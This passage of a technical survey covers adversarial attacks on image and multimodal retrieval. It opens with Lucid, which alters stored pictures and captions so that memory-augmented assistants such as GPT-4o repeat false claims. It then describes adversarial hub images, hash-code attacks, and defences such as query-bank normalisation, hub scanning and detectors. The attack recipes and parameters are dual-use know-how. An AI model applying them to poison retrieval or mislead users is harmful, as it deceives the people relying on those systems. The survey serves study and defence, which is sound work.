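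Lucid is a targeted transfer attack on stored images. It picks a target image whose caption contradicts the right answer to a question, then alters the user's picture to maximise

similarity to the target image + λ × similarity to the target's caption

where λ sets the weight of the caption. The second term should make a language model describe the picture as if it were the target. Each image takes 1,000 steps at a budget of 16/255, with three CLIP models as surrogates. Four of the five memory systems use GME, an Alibaba embedder built on a multimodal language model, so the test also bears on transfer to newer kinds of encoder.

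Bouzidi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's answers contained the false claim 58.4% of the time on average when the altered picture arrived in a new part of the conversation. The rate ranged from 37.5% to 81.3% across the memory systems. When they replaced a picture the user had already discussed, 61.6% of responses resembled the attacker's target on average. The loss of correct answers was much smaller, at about 17%.

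These figures probably overstate the effect of the pixel changes. The paper presents Lucid as an attack on images alone, but its appendix also describes changing the stored captions. In one example, the new caption of a dog photograph names the wrong breed at both the beginning and the end. For newly added pictures, the appendix describes storing the target's caption with the user's picture.

The text of the conversation also makes retrieval easy. One message accompanying a picture is a question about whether the food is safe given the user's allergies, and the later test question is almost the same. Even after heavy blurring, the systems retrieved the added pictures for 87.5% to 100% of questions. The text was probably enough for retrieval, so GME's high retrieval rates are poor evidence that perturbations made on CLIP transfer to it.

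Another difficulty is that the false answer is "yes" in two of the four categories of added pictures. Bouzidi and colleagues don't report how often the models answer "yes" about the unaltered picture. A cleaner test would store the altered and unaltered versions with the same accurate caption and compare the answers.

The attack's success depended heavily on the generator. In one memory system, the attack on already discussed pictures succeeded 75.7% to 89.2% of the time with four models from OpenAI and Google, but only 6.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Claude, the system still retrieved the altered picture for 80.8% of questions, so the attack failed mostly after retrieval.

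### Why one target does not cover other queries

An image aimed at "red bicycle" will probably also appear for "a bike painted red". Let a be the cosine between the altered image and its target, and b the cosine between the target and another query. Geometry then guarantees that

cos(image, other query) ≥ ab − √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

With a = 0.96, as on ImageBind at 16/255, and a close paraphrase at b = 0.9, the cosine is at least 0.74, compared with about 0.29 for a genuine photograph. For an unrelated query with b = 0.2, the guaranteed minimum is −0.08, which doesn't help the attacker.

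The actual cosine may be higher than the minimum. Because of the modality gap, texts on different subjects can lie fairly close together, and an image moved among them may be retrieved for a few queries that the attacker never considered. But the objective contains only one target, so these extra matches are accidental. A seller who wants the phone to appear under both "red bicycle" and "tomato soup" has to optimise for both.

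## Images that are retrieved for thousands of unrelated queries

A seller who wants a phone advertisement to appear under both "red bicycle" and "tomato soup" can aim the image at a vector between the two. If the two queries have a cosine of 0.2 with each other, the vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.77 with both. A correct photograph usually has only about 0.3 with its caption. Adding more queries lowers the 0.77, but it soon levels off. For n queries that all have a cosine of ρ with one another, their average direction has a cosine with each of them of

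√( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

With ρ = 0.2, this is 0.46 for 100 queries, and it never falls below 0.447 no matter how many queries the seller adds. A single image could therefore outrank the correct photographs for very many queries. Such an image is called a *hub*, and hubs also arise by accident.

### Why hubs arise without an attacker

To find hubs in a collection, count how often each point x appears among the k nearest neighbours of the other points. This count, Nₖ(x), always averages k. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, showed that in high-dimensional data a few points usually have very high counts while many have almost none. They measured how lopsided the counts are by their skewness:

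skewness = E[ (Nₖ − μ)³ ] / σ³

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. For 10,000 random points with normally distributed coordinates and k = 5, the skewness was 0.118 in three dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

The cause is each point's distance from the centre of the data. In d dimensions, these random points lie about √d from the centre, give or take roughly 0.7 for any d. In 100 dimensions, nearly all of them are in a thin shell with a radius of about 10. The average squared distance from a point at radius r to the others is r² + d, so a point at radius 10 is typically 14.1 from the others, while one at radius 8.6 is typically 13.2 away.

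That small advantage matters because distances in 100 dimensions are all so similar. In three dimensions, most points have some neighbour very close by, so a central position helps much less. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls points that become hubs this way "nuisance hubs", since they need not resemble their neighbours in any meaningful sense.

Real data usually forms clusters. In most of the 50 datasets that Radovanović and colleagues examined, how often a point was a near neighbour of other points depended more on its distance from the centre of its own cluster than from the centre of the whole dataset.

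Cosine similarity produced no such hubs in the normally distributed data because the points were spread evenly in all directions, so no direction was central. Captions in an image-text encoder have a central direction because they cluster on one side of the space. *NeighborRetr* (2025) notes that even CLIP has natural hubs. If the 25,000 captions in the MS COCO test below were shared equally among the 5,000 images, each image would rank first for five captions. On ImageBind, the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 captions.

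The middle of the data is empty, so an item that an attacker places there has little competition for retrieval. *Can You Trust The Vectors In Your Vector Database* reports that malicious vectors injected near the centre appeared in up to 99.85% of top-ten results. That attack writes vectors directly into the database, but an attacker who can only upload images has to find pixels that produce a vector near the centre.

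### Turning any image into a hub

Zhang and colleagues do this in two steps. The attacker first collects about 100 sample queries qᵢ, runs them through the text encoder h, scales each embedding to length 1 and takes the average:

c = (1/n) Σᵢ h(qᵢ) / ‖h(qᵢ)‖

The attacker then takes any image x, such as an advertisement, and runs the single-target attack from the previous section, maximising cos( f(x + δ), c ) within the budget ε. The only difference is that the target c is an average and need not be the embedding of any real text. Aiming at the average is the same as raising the image's mean similarity to all the sample queries. For an image embedding v of length 1,

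mean cosine with the queries = v · c = ‖c‖ cos(v, c)

and ‖c‖ is fixed once the attacker has chosen the queries.

Zhang and colleagues made 100 such hubs for each encoder, each from a different set of sample captions and a randomly chosen photograph. They added the hubs one at a time to a gallery of 5,000 MS COCO photographs and tested each on 25,000 captions. The attacker had white-box access and a perturbation budget of 16/255. All the encoders date from 2023 or earlier.

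| Encoder | Hub ranks first | Hub in top ten | Correct image ranks first, without hub | Correct image ranks first, with hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% | 48.4% | 10.9% |
| OpenCLIP, vision transformer | 84.4% | 98.9% | 48.5% | 11.3% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet-50 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 28.3% | 1.4% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% | 18.8% | 8.8% |

In one comparison on ImageBind, the adversarial hub ranked first for 21,136 captions, about 207 times as many as the strongest natural hub. With the pixel budget halved to 8/255, the hub ranked first for many fewer captions, but it was still in the top ten for 96.4% of captions.

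The method also works on sound. In a gallery of 816 audio clips, an altered clip ranked first for 52.2% of text queries on ImageBind and 58.0% on AudioCLIP. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) argue in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* that a hub can also be a text. According to slides from NTT (2026), hub texts are harder to find because gradient descent doesn't work directly on words. Luo and colleagues mention that in multimodal RAG, an attacker can likewise try to mislead every query with a single irrelevant entry.

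### Why the hub outranks the correct image

On ImageBind, the average of all the caption embeddings has a mean cosine similarity of 0.454 with the individual captions. The altered image reaches 0.392, so its cosine similarity with the average is about 0.86. Photographs have a mean of only 0.311 with their own captions, so the altered image is on average closer to a caption than the photograph it describes.

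The attack's success depends on how much the captions have in common. The cosine between a random caption and the others averages 0.219, close to the 0.2 in the example at the start of this section. If unrelated captions had a cosine of zero with one another, the average of 100 captions would have a cosine of only 0.1 with each, and the attack would fail.

The formula also helps explain why 100 sample queries are enough. With ρ = 0.2, the average of 100 queries has a cosine of about 0.98 with the average of all possible queries. With ten, it would be about 0.85. Zhang and colleagues found that the hub's success levelled off at around 100 queries, or 0.4% of the test captions.

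Aiming at the geometric median, another kind of central point, worked as well as aiming at the average, with a success rate of 85.3%. Aiming at the medoid, the real caption closest to the rest, cut the success rate to 11.8%. Even the most central caption has details that move it away from the others, while averaging cancels most of those details.

### Searching with a photograph

When Zhang and colleagues searched with bird photographs instead of captions, the hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries on ImageBind. But it was in the top three for 39.5%, the top five for 62.2% and the top ten for 87.7%. The test used 5,724 query photographs and a gallery of 200, one for each species, and the attacker aimed the hub at the average of sample photographs.

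Zhang and colleagues suggest that the modality gap is responsible, because the other images are much closer to the query when it is an image than when it is text. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between random images is 0.292, compared with 0.014 between a random image and the captions.

A good photograph of the right species can therefore rank above the hub. But the gallery holds only one photograph of each species, and the hub matches the query better than most of the others do, so it usually ranks close behind the correct photograph. This makes the attack more useful against a shop that displays ten results than against a RAG system that uses only the first.

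The high top-ten figure may also be partly due to the small gallery. With only 200 photographs, even an ordinary one would appear in the top ten for about 5% of queries. If the gallery had 50 photographs of each species, a hub that ranks below close matches would probably drop out of the top ten.

### Hubs for a single subject

An operator can easily notice an advertisement that appears under every search. An attacker can instead make a *concept-specific hub* by averaging only queries about one subject. Zhang and colleagues defined subjects in two ways on MS COCO. In the first, each subject was a word, such as "cars", and the attacker averaged every caption containing it. In the second, an algorithm sorted the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters with similar embeddings, and each cluster was a subject.

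| Hub on ImageBind | First for its own subject | Top ten for its own subject | First for captions in general | Top ten for captions in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their average is not especially close to any of them. Clustering groups captions that are close together, so a cluster is an easier target.

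The perfect score may partly reflect how the test was set up. The clusters contained 25 captions on average, and the attacker used more than 20 for each subject, so probably few unseen captions were left to test. The cluster hubs were also more conspicuous than the word hubs. Ranking first for 8.6% of captions means about 2,150 first places, 21 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

### When the attacker lacks the right queries

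An attacker may not know what users type, so Zhang and colleagues made hubs from captions in other datasets and tested them on MS COCO captions. The table gives the share of queries for which the hub ranked first. For concept-specific hubs, the share counts only queries about the hub's subject.

| Source of the sample queries | Universal hub | Word hub | Cluster hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO itself | 85.1% | 28.6% | 100% |
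| MSR-VTT, captions of videos | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |
| AudioCaps, captions of sounds | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| CUB-200, a bird dataset | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |

Universal hubs are much less effective on another dataset because its average caption embedding points in a different direction. Concept-specific hubs lose less of their effectiveness, since captions about dogs are similar across datasets.

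The word hubs did better with video captions than with MS COCO's own captions, which is hard to explain unless the tests covered different words. For the cluster hubs, Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions of both datasets together before picking the attacker's samples, which helped the attacker find outside captions that matched a group of real queries. A fairer test would form the groups from the outside captions alone.

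### When the attacker lacks the encoder

In each test, Zhang and colleagues used three of their four encoders as surrogates and attacked the fourth. The transferred hubs ranked first for about 76% of captions on ImageBind and the OpenCLIP transformer, and almost never on the other two encoders. ImageBind and the OpenCLIP transformer are closely related, so both successful attacks had a near copy of the attacked model among the surrogates.

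The hubs that failed to transfer were still closer to the captions than a random image would be, but they ranked too low for users to see them. Their median ranks were about 600 on AudioCLIP and 760 on the ResNet-50 model, compared with about 2,500 for a random image. In a separate test, cluster hubs made on ImageBind ranked first for 100% of their subject's captions on OpenCLIP, but transfer between less closely related encoders was again much weaker.

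Zhang and colleagues adapted the query-based attack from a random search called Square Attack. It needs no surrogate, but it does need a service that returns embeddings or similarity scores, as some commercial APIs do. A search page that shows only its results would give the attacker much less guidance. With up to 100,000 queries per image, the attack rarely ranked the hub first, but it put the hub in the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions, depending on the encoder.

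The test closest to a real service used an image-search application from Pinecone, a company that sells a vector database. The application runs a proprietary variant of CLIP, and the attacker had only the public OpenCLIP transformer. With the same 200 bird photographs in the gallery, the hub ranked first for 7.5% of query photographs and in the top five for 31.7%. The top-five rate was about half the 61.0% reached by white-box attacks on the OpenCLIP transformer.

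This shows that a public model can be a useful surrogate for a private one. But the application comes from a tutorial, the gallery is tiny, and an ordinary photograph would be in the top five for about 2.5% of queries, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a customer's gallery of millions of images.

### Query-bank normalisation

An operator can reduce a hub's advantage by checking how similar each image is to queries in general. Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues (2021), in *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation*, developed a method for natural hubs that Zhang and colleagues later tried on adversarial ones. The operator stores a bank of N typical queries bᵢ and replaces the cosine between a query q and an image embedding g with

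score(q, g) = exp( β cos(q, g) ) / Σᵢ exp( β cos(bᵢ, g) )

where β controls how strong the correction is. Bogolin and colleagues found that 20 worked well. An image that resembles every query in the bank has a large denominator, which lowers its score.

The example below uses β = 20 and assumes that one bank query in 1,000 is about the same subject as the user's query. The cosines for the correct photograph and the universal hub are ImageBind averages, and those for the concept-specific hub are invented.

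| Image | Cosine with queries on the subject | Cosine with other queries | Score, multiplied by N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct photograph | 0.311 | 0.014 | 275 |
| Universal hub | 0.392 | 0.392 | 1 |
| Concept-specific hub | 0.600 | 0.200 | 749 |

The universal hub drops from second place to last. The concept-specific hub stays first because most of the bank is about other subjects, so this hub looks much like an ordinary image that matches its subject well.

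Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageBind:

| Hub | First, no defence | First, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Word, own subject | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Cluster, own subject | 100% | 95.3% |

The universal hub's median rank fell from 1 to about 700, though it was still in the top ten for 12.2% of captions. Retrieval of the correct photographs recovered to 49.7%, slightly above the 48.4% before any attack, because the method also suppresses natural hubs. Bogolin and colleagues had also found that the skewness of the counts on MS COCO fell from 0.56 to 0.16. Zhang and colleagues tried JPEG compression and other image transformations too, but those made ordinary searches worse.

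A bank with more queries about the hub's subject might work better, because a correct photograph matches only some of those queries while the hub matches nearly all of them. But the operator would need that many queries for every subject an attacker might choose.

The query bank must also resemble what users search for. Bogolin and colleagues tested this on video retrieval. Without normalisation, the correct video ranked first for 14.9% of queries. A bank of 5,000 captions from the same dataset raised that to 17.1%, but a bank of film descriptions lowered it to 11.6%. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) also found that query banks from other datasets gave worse results.

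To avoid this harm, Bogolin and colleagues apply the correction only when the top result for the user's query also ranks first for at least one query in the bank. This brought accuracy on the film descriptions back to 14.9%. But with this condition, the method does nothing about a concept-specific hub if the bank has no queries on its subject.

Zhang and colleagues consider the method to require too much computation for large galleries that change constantly, because the operator has to repeat the calculations after every upload. An operator who updates only periodically leaves new hubs unchecked between updates. Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that is over 100 times faster and compares each image only with its nearest queries in the bank. With this variant, the universal hub returned to the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

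This may take less computation than they suggest. A new image doesn't change any other image's denominator, so the operator only has to compare the new image with the N bank queries and check whether it now ranks first for any of them. With a bank of a million queries, that means a million cosines per upload, a modest calculation for a graphics processor. Keeping the bank representative is probably harder.

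### Scanning a gallery for hubs

Operators can also search for hubs and remove them. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source scanner, developed largely at Cisco, that runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the top 20 results. The scanner gives more weight to high positions and compares each item's count with the median, because a few extreme hubs would distort the mean.

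The scanner also sorts the queries into C clusters and measures how evenly an item's appearances are spread among them:

spread = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log C

where pⱼ is the share of the item's appearances that come from cluster j. An item that appears equally often in every cluster has a spread of 1, and one that appears in only a single cluster has a spread of 0. Universal hubs scored 0.92 and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06.

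Habler and colleagues planted ten universal hubs in each of two galleries of about 5,000 images, one from MS COCO and one of food photographs. In both, nine of the scanner's ten highest-scoring items were planted hubs, and its top 20 included all ten. They then planted ten malicious hubs aimed at single subjects, together with 15 harmless universal hubs. The harmless hubs filled the top ten places, so a reviewer who checked only those would have missed every malicious hub. When the scanner used only queries on the targeted subject, it found all ten malicious hubs.

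An operator wouldn't know in advance which subject to scan. The food gallery covers 101 dishes, so checking ten items for each would produce about 1,000 alerts for 5,010 photographs. A fixed score threshold could reduce that number. In a scan of a million ordinary web passages, no passage scored above 10, while the planted hubs had scored between 13 and 17. But the planted hubs came from much smaller collections, so the same threshold may not separate hubs from ordinary items in a large gallery.

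The planted hubs may also have been easier to detect than those in a real attack. Habler and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without finding an image that produces them within a pixel budget, so their hubs could sit closer to the centre of the queries. The attacker also did not try to avoid the scanner. Someone who knew about it could stop the optimisation early, or upload several weaker hubs that each appear for fewer queries.

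The choice of sample queries matters for image search too. In these tests, half of the scanner's queries were random gallery items and half were the centres of item clusters. A hub made for text searches is designed to match captions and, because of the modality gap, may not be close to many other images. For a text-to-image search, it would be safer to scan with real text queries, which the scanner also accepts.

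## Attacks on image retrieval that uses binary hash codes

An image embedding of 512 four-byte numbers takes up 2,048 bytes, so a gallery of a hundred million images needs about 205 gigabytes. To save memory, some systems replace the embedding with a *hash code*, a short binary vector. At 64 bits per image, the same gallery needs 0.8 gigabytes, and a computer can compare two codes quickly by counting the bits that differ.

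In *deep hashing*, a neural network f computes K real values from an image x, and their signs form the code:

h(x) = sign( f(x) )

Each bit is +1 or −1. For example, the outputs (0.9, −0.4, 0.02, −1.3) give the code + − + −. The number of bits in which two codes differ is their *Hamming distance*:

d(h₁, h₂) = ½ ( K − h₁ · h₂ )

The search returns the images whose codes are closest to the query's code. Most of the networks in this section were trained on labelled photographs to give similar codes to images that share a label and different codes to images that don't. Researchers count a search result as correct if it shares a label with the query.

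### Getting a gradient past the sign function

Projected gradient descent doesn't work directly on hash codes. Each bit is the sign of a network output, so it stays the same if the output changes from −1.3 to −0.2, for example. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so the attacker gets a gradient of zero for every pixel.

The usual solution is to replace the sign with a smooth function that resembles it, tanh(α f(x)). For an output value f, its slope is

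α ( 1 − tanh²(α f) )

With α = 1, the curve is close to the sign function but almost flat for large outputs, with a slope of only 0.0002 at an output of 5. With α = 0.1, the slope at that output is 0.079, over 400 times as large, but the curve approximates the sign function poorly. Attackers therefore start with a small α to get a useful gradient and raise α to 1 as the attack proceeds.

### Moving an image away from its own code

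The first attack on deep hashing was HAG, from *Adversarial Examples for Hamming Space Search* (2018). It is untargeted and alters the query image so that its new code differs from the original in as many bits as possible:

maximise d( h(x + δ), h(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, calculate that in an ideal 64-bit system with many classes, the codes of two classes differ in 32 bits on average and almost always in 20 to 44. An attacker therefore only has to flip about half the bits in an image's code to put it as far from its own class as from an unrelated one.

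Hashing studies measure retrieval by *mean average precision* (MAP). For each correct result, they calculate the share of results up to that position that are correct, then average these shares for each query and then over all queries. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval*, tested the HAG attack on a hashing model called DPH, with white-box access and a perturbation budget of 8/255. With 32-bit codes, HAG cut MAP from 77.5% to 13.3% on NUS-WIDE (193,734 gallery photographs) and from 57.4% to 14.0% on MS COCO (about 118,000).

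### Moving an image towards a class

A targeted attacker wants the search to return images of a chosen class, such as cats. In *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020) combine the codes of several cat photographs by a majority vote on each bit, rather than copy the code of one photograph that might be unusual. They call the result an *anchor code* and the attack DHTA.

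Suppose three cat photographs have these six-bit codes:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Bit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | + | + | − | + | − | + |
| Cat B | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| Cat C | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| Anchor code | + | + | − | + | − | − |

The anchor code differs from A's code in one bit and from B's and C's in two bits each, an average of 1.67 bits over the three photographs. Copying A's code would raise the average to 2, and copying B's or C's would raise it to 2.33.

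No other code has a lower average distance. The total distance is the sum of the disagreements at each bit, and the attacker can choose each bit independently, so taking the majority value at every bit gives the lowest total. At bit 1, for example, + disagrees with one photograph and − disagrees with two. This vote is like averaging queries to make a hub, except that the result is itself a valid code.

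DHTA then alters the query image to bring its code close to the anchor code hₐ:

maximise (1/K) hₐ · tanh( α f(x + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Bai and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value to 0.032 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 8/255, and ran 2,000 steps per image. They kept α at 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps and raised it to 1 over the remaining 1,000. They computed each anchor code from nine images. The attacker had white-box access to a hashing model built on VGG-11, an image classifier from 2014.

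The table shows results for 100 query images on a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 images. The figures for the target class are *targeted MAP* (t-MAP), which counts a result as correct if it belongs to the class the attacker chose.

| Code length | Unaltered query, own class | Unaltered query, target class | Altered towards one image's code, target class | Altered towards the anchor code, target class |
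|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 51.0% | 3.8% | 44.4% | 63.7% |
| 32 bits | 62.7% | 1.4% | 58.3% | 77.8% |
| 48 bits | 67.8% | 1.6% | 62.5% | 82.3% |
| 64 bits | 70.1% | 2.0% | 65.6% | 82.1% |

The altered queries retrieved the attacker's class more reliably than genuine queries retrieved their own, probably because the anchor code is nearer the middle of its class than the codes of many genuine photographs. Three images were enough to produce an anchor code with this effect.

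On NUS-WIDE, the attack raised t-MAP with 32-bit codes from 36.0% to 85.7%. The starting value is high because Bai and colleagues kept only the 20 most frequent labels, so an unaltered query often finds images of the target class by chance. On JHMDB, a collection of 928 short video clips, the attack raised t-MAP from 6.3% to 62.0%.

The attacker can choose a class that the hashing model never saw in training. With ten such classes from ImageNet and 32-bit codes, t-MAP was 54.1%. The network had apparently learned features that gave images of the same unseen class similar codes.

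Bai and colleagues describe the altered images as very similar to the originals. On ImageNet, the root-mean-square change was about 2.1 levels per pixel value. In an experiment by Sen and colleagues, people who could see the original began to notice a perturbation of roughly that size on one photograph.

In all these tests, the attacker altered the query. A seller could use the same method on a stored image, for instance by taking the vote over photographs that shoppers are likely to use as queries.

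### Choosing a better target code

An anchor code ignores every class except the target, so it may also be close to images of other classes. Yuan and colleagues add the other images to the vote with a negative weight:

target code = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼ bⱼ )

Here the bᵢ are codes of images that share a label with the target, the bⱼ are codes of images that don't, and the weights w balance the two groups. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives nearly the same formula for an untargeted attack, which moves the image away from the code instead of towards it.

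Using this target code, Yuan and colleagues reached a t-MAP of 58.0% on MS COCO with 32-bit codes, compared with 53.4% for DHTA. Their attack needed only 100 steps per image. The untargeted version cut MAP on NUS-WIDE to 11.9%, slightly lower than HAG did.

Yuan and colleagues also used the target codes themselves as queries, which shows how well an attack would do if it produced exactly the code it aimed for. On NUS-WIDE with 32 bits, DHTA's anchor codes and altered images both scored 70.9%. This suggests that, with white-box access and a budget of 8/255, the result on this model depended almost entirely on the choice of code, since finding suitable pixels was hardly difficult.

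### Training a network to make the perturbations

DHTA starts from scratch for each image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Prototype-supervised Adversarial Network for Targeted Attack of Deep Hashing*, instead train a network, ProS-GAN, that produces an altered image in a single pass. It has three parts:

- PrototypeNet turns a target label into a code that is close to images with that label and far from the others.
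- The generator takes the user's image and PrototypeNet's description of the label and produces the altered image.
- The discriminator tries to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make its images look natural.

The generator's training rewards a code close to the target and penalises large pixel changes, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that the change to every pixel stays within a fixed limit.

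*DiffHash* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProS-GAN takes about ten hours to train on NUS-WIDE and then 0.06 seconds per image. This suits an attacker who wants to alter thousands of images against one known model.

ProS-GAN's success varies a lot between datasets. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with 32-bit codes, its t-MAP was 74.3% on NUS-WIDE, slightly higher than DHTA's, but only 33.3% on MS COCO, 20 points below DHTA's. They suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings and that PrototypeNet performs poorly on images with many labels. Two of ProS-GAN's developers worked on this evaluation, so an unfair test seems unlikely.

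### One perturbation for many images

An attacker can also compute a single *universal perturbation* and add it to any photograph. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) does this for retrieval that uses continuous embeddings, not hash codes. The attack is untargeted and tries to reverse each query's ranking.

The method first groups training images with similar embeddings into clusters. For each training image, the attacker's ideal ranking starts with the most distant cluster and ends with the nearest. The method adjusts the perturbation to move the actual ranking towards this ideal, giving more weight to the top positions, and repeats this over the whole training set. It also resizes the images at random, because a perturbation made for one image size can fail at another.

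The perturbation cut precision by at least half on two standard collections of landmark photographs, Oxford5k and Paris6k. Li and colleagues also report that it disturbed the rankings of Google Images, but that result dates from 2018 and is weak evidence about the service today.

One proposal for attackers who lack the real system's weights is to train a substitute model to reproduce its rankings. They must still know the system's architecture and collect many ranked lists.

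Later work applied universal perturbations to hashing. Liu and colleagues list *Targeted Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Hash Networks* (2024), which steers many images towards one target, and *Once and for All* (2024), which attacks face retrieval.

### Using a text description as the guide

Most of these attacks represent the target by a label. A label such as "dog" leaves out most of what a picture shows, and an attacker may not have labelled images at all. DiffHash uses a written description of a target image instead. The attack works as follows:

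1. A multimodal language model writes five short descriptions of the target image, and CLIP filters out those that match it poorly.
2. A small network, trained on 5,000 images, turns the text into a hash code close to that of the target image.
3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, converts the user's image into its compressed internal representation.
4. Over 30 steps, the attack changes that representation to bring its code closer to the one from the text, while limiting how much the picture changes.
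5. Stable Diffusion converts the result back into pixels.

Liu and colleagues tested DiffHash on CSQ, a 2020 hashing method, with a ResNet-50 network. With 32-bit codes, DiffHash reached a t-MAP of 80.0% on NUS-WIDE and 59.4% on MS COCO, about four points higher than the best earlier attack on each dataset. DiffHash took 19.5 seconds per image, so ProS-GAN would be faster overall for an attacker with more than about 1,850 images.

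DiffHash had its biggest advantage when the attack was transferred to a model that used a different network from the surrogate. It reached a t-MAP of 61% to 67% across five networks, while DHTA reached only 11% to 12%, barely more than unaltered images. This may be because changing what a picture appears to show affects different networks more similarly than fine pixel noise does.

There is reason to doubt these comparisons, because Liu and colleagues may have run a weak version of DHTA. They report that DHTA, with direct access to the model, reached a t-MAP of only 36.1% on NUS-WIDE, about half of what Yuan and colleagues found. The different hashing models may explain part of the gap, but in the earlier test, the scores of DHTA's altered images almost exactly matched those of their anchor codes.

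It is also uncertain whether DiffHash's images stay within the pixel budget. DiffHash gives 8/255 as the limit for the comparison, but its procedure has no step that clips pixels to that limit. Converting an image to Stable Diffusion's internal representation and back can change fine detail by more than 8/255 even without an attack.

### Training the hashing model to resist

Yuan and colleagues also use their target codes for defence, through *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacked images. For each training image, they run a seven-step attack that moves the image away from the code of its class. They then train the network to give the altered image the class's code. They keep the original training objective to preserve ordinary search quality.

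The table gives MAP averaged over four code lengths from 16 to 64 bits. Yuan and colleagues used their own untargeted attack at 8/255, which was stronger than HAG, and ran it again on the retrained models.

| Dataset | No attack, before training | No attack, after training | Attack, before training | Attack, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-25K | 82.0% | 72.8% | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| NUS-WIDE | 77.5% | 60.8% | 11.9% | 50.3% |
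| MS COCO | 56.8% | 49.6% | 10.8% | 32.0% |

The training helps considerably, but on NUS-WIDE it lowers MAP on ordinary searches by 17 points. An earlier method, ATRDH, lowered it by only 11 points there but left the model about 12 points weaker under attack. Few operators would accept either drop for every user to stop an attack that may be rare.

The training helped less against targeted attacks on Flickr-25K than on NUS-WIDE. With 32-bit codes, it lowered the t-MAP of Yuan and colleagues' own attack from 88.9% to 76.5% on Flickr-25K and from 74.0% to 39.4% on NUS-WIDE.

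Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial training, using a faster method designed for classifiers, and found that it reduced accuracy more for hashing models than it does for classifiers, so they chose to detect attacks instead.

### Detecting altered queries

Xiao and colleagues' detector needs no examples of attacks. It makes three checks and rejects a query if any of them gives an unusual value compared with genuine images:

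- It measures the average Hamming distance between the query and its top results. An untargeted attack often moves the image to a region where no class has its codes, so even the best matches are far away.
- It measures how far the network's outputs are from exactly +1 or −1. A targeted attack tends to push them much closer to these values than a genuine image does.
- It blurs the image slightly and compares the outputs before and after. Blurring tends to remove a perturbation but has little effect on a genuine photograph.

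They tested the detector on CSQ at 8/255 and set the thresholds so that it wrongly rejected 5% of genuine queries. The table shows the share of untargeted (HAG) and targeted (DHTA) attacks it missed.

| Dataset | HAG, blur check only | HAG, all checks | DHTA, blur check only | DHTA, all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 26.9% | 0.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.8% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
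| MS COCO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| NUS-WIDE | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.3% | 1.3% |

These miss rates are very low, but with this many false alarms, a service with a million image searches a day would wrongly reject 50,000 of them. The detector may be more useful for choosing which uploads to inspect than for blocking queries.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack designed to pass all three checks. In the attacker's best case, detection fell to about 40%, but only about 45% of attempts produced a working image. If that detection rate applies to the working images, roughly 27% of attempts would succeed undetected, and the attacker can try again with another image.

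The search uses only the sign of each output, so outputs of 0.6 and 0.99 give the same bit. An adaptive attack may therefore work better if it stops pushing each output once it reaches a value typical of genuine images. Xiao and colleagues' attacker instead pushed the outputs as far from +1 and −1 as possible, which makes it harder to keep each output on the right side of zero.

### Are short codes easier to attack than embeddings?

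Hash codes could make an attack harder because a pixel change has no effect until it flips a bit. They could also make an attack easier because the attacker only has to give each of the network's outputs the right sign.

DHTA seems to need a larger perturbation budget than attacks on continuous embeddings. With 32-bit codes on ImageNet, its t-MAP was 25.4% at about 2.6/255 and 61.3% at about 5/255. On ImageBind, a perturbation of 1/255 was nearly always enough. But the two tests used different networks and measures of success, so the difference may be unrelated to the binary codes.

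DHTA's t-MAP rose with longer codes, but so did the accuracy of ordinary searches. The attacked queries scored about 1.2 times as high as genuine ones at every length, which suggests that both rose because longer codes describe the classes better.

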